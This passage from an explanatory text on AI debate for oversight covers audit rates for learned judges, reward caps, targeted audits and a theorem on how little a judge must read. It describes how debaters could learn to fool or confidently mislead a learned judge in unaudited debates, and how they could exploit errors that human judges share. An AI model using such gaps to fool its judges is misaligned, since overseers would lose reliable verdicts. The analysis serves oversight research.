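| 5% | 10.8 times | 21.6% |
| 10% | 20.6 times | 41.2% |
| 25% | 50 times | 100% |

The table assumes a 2% audit rate and a variance of 0.25 for human verdicts. At 25% disagreement the audits save no human verdicts, and above that, having people judge everything takes fewer verdicts.

Some disagreement is unavoidable when the judge is drawn at random. If 70% of the pool would rule for Alice after a certain debate, a learned judge that correctly predicts the majority will still disagree with a random auditor 30% of the time. Audits therefore save the least human judging on questions that divide the pool. Debaters also look for arguments that the learned judge overrates, and each one they find increases disagreement.

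#### Shortcuts that weaken the guarantee

A few rewards of 50 or −49 among thousands of ones and zeros may make training unstable, so developers might cap them. But a cap brings back the incentive to fool the learned judge. Suppose the lowest possible reward is −10. If Alice uses a trick that always fools the learned judge and never fools a person, her expected reward is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = 0.78,

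when it should be zero.

Developers could also concentrate audits on the debates where they expect mistakes. Say the learned judge has low confidence on a fifth of debates and disagrees with people on half of those, but never disagrees with people on the rest. If developers audit only the low-confidence fifth, the same number of audits covers 10% of it. The added variance falls from 4.9 to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.9, and they need only about 9% as many human verdicts as with full human judging. But a debater can then learn arguments that make the learned judge confidently wrong, and nobody audits those debates. Auditing the rest at a low rate restores the guarantee, but any mistakes found there will add a lot of noise.

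Audits also give developers new human verdicts on current debates, which they can use to retrain the learned judge. Retraining corrects known errors, and debaters then search for new ones. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than repeated retraining to keep working as models become more capable, because the critic improves along with the solver. Debate and retraining can be combined, though none of the training experiments described here used human audits.

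### Giving the judge less to check

Developers can keep human judges but ask each of them to do less, most simply by shortening the debate. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judge's accuracy didn't measurably change, so a single critique had provided most of the benefit. Rebuttals may still matter in training, as they did for the weakened judge in the Google DeepMind experiments.

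Theorists have tried to reduce the need for human judgment further. They treat it as an *oracle*, a source of answers that a procedure can consult but not look inside, and try to settle hard questions while consulting it as rarely as possible. Both *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) take this approach. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, also limits the work of the honest debater. As Elasky and colleagues describe it, an honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains no advantage from using exponentially more. One debater writes out a long computation, the other disputes a step, and the judge checks only that step.

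#### Debate query complexity

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses how little a judge needs to read. Two debaters take turns writing messages about a yes-or-no question on an input of n bits. A verifier, which represents the judge, may read only some of the bits of the input and the messages. The question's *debate query complexity* is the smallest number of bits the verifier can read while still allowing an honest debater to secure the right verdict, whatever the opponent does. The length of the debate doesn't count towards this number.

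Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)},

where f is the question and DQC(f) is its debate query complexity. PSPACE is the class of problems that perfect debaters can settle before a fast judge, and "/poly" means that the verifier may also use a fixed set of notes for each input length, provided the notes aren't too long. So whenever debate can settle a question efficiently, it can do so with a verifier who reads a number of bits proportional to log n. Doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed number of bits to the verifier's reading.

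The proof uses cross-examination:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation.
2. Bob either accepts the computation or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier reads which step Bob named, Alice's result for that step, and the two earlier values that it depends on.
4. If the result doesn't follow from those two values, Alice loses.

For a computation with s steps, the verifier reads log₂ s bits to identify a step and three more to check it, which comes to 23 bits for about a million steps (2²⁰). To prove the theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take an ordinary debate and have Alice write out all the work that its verifier would have done. The new verifier then only has to check one step of that work.

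The verifier can't do much better than this. If it reads k bits, and each bit determines which one it reads next, there are at most 2ᵏ bits it could end up reading. A question whose answer can depend on any of n bits therefore requires reading at least log₂ n bits. Letting the verifier choose at random what to read makes no difference for problems in PSPACE.

#### From bits to people

The sum that fooled Wang's judge shows how this could help a person. If a critic pointed to the line 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, almost anyone could give the right verdict in a few seconds. If judges needed two minutes per debate instead of fifteen, 100,000 verdicts would cost $60,000 at $18 an hour, not counting preparation. Developers could use the savings to pay for panels of judges or more frequent audits.

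However, the judge's instructions have to allow for this. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. She might have reached the right answer despite a mistake in her reasoning, so a judge who found one could still have to solve the problem. Many arguments also don't break down into steps that someone can check separately. Whether a bridge design assumes too little wind depends on the whole site, and a judge who sees a single line may lack that context.

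The theorem also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, but human judges do. Suppose Alice has written a million correct steps and each judge would wrongly reject one in a thousand of them. Each judge would then reject about a thousand correct steps, and a dishonest Bob needs to name only one of these to win. If the steps differ from judge to judge, random selection and concealment keep Bob from knowing which one to name, so he wins only about one debate in a thousand. If every judge in the pool would reject the same thousand steps, he can learn which ones they are and win every time.
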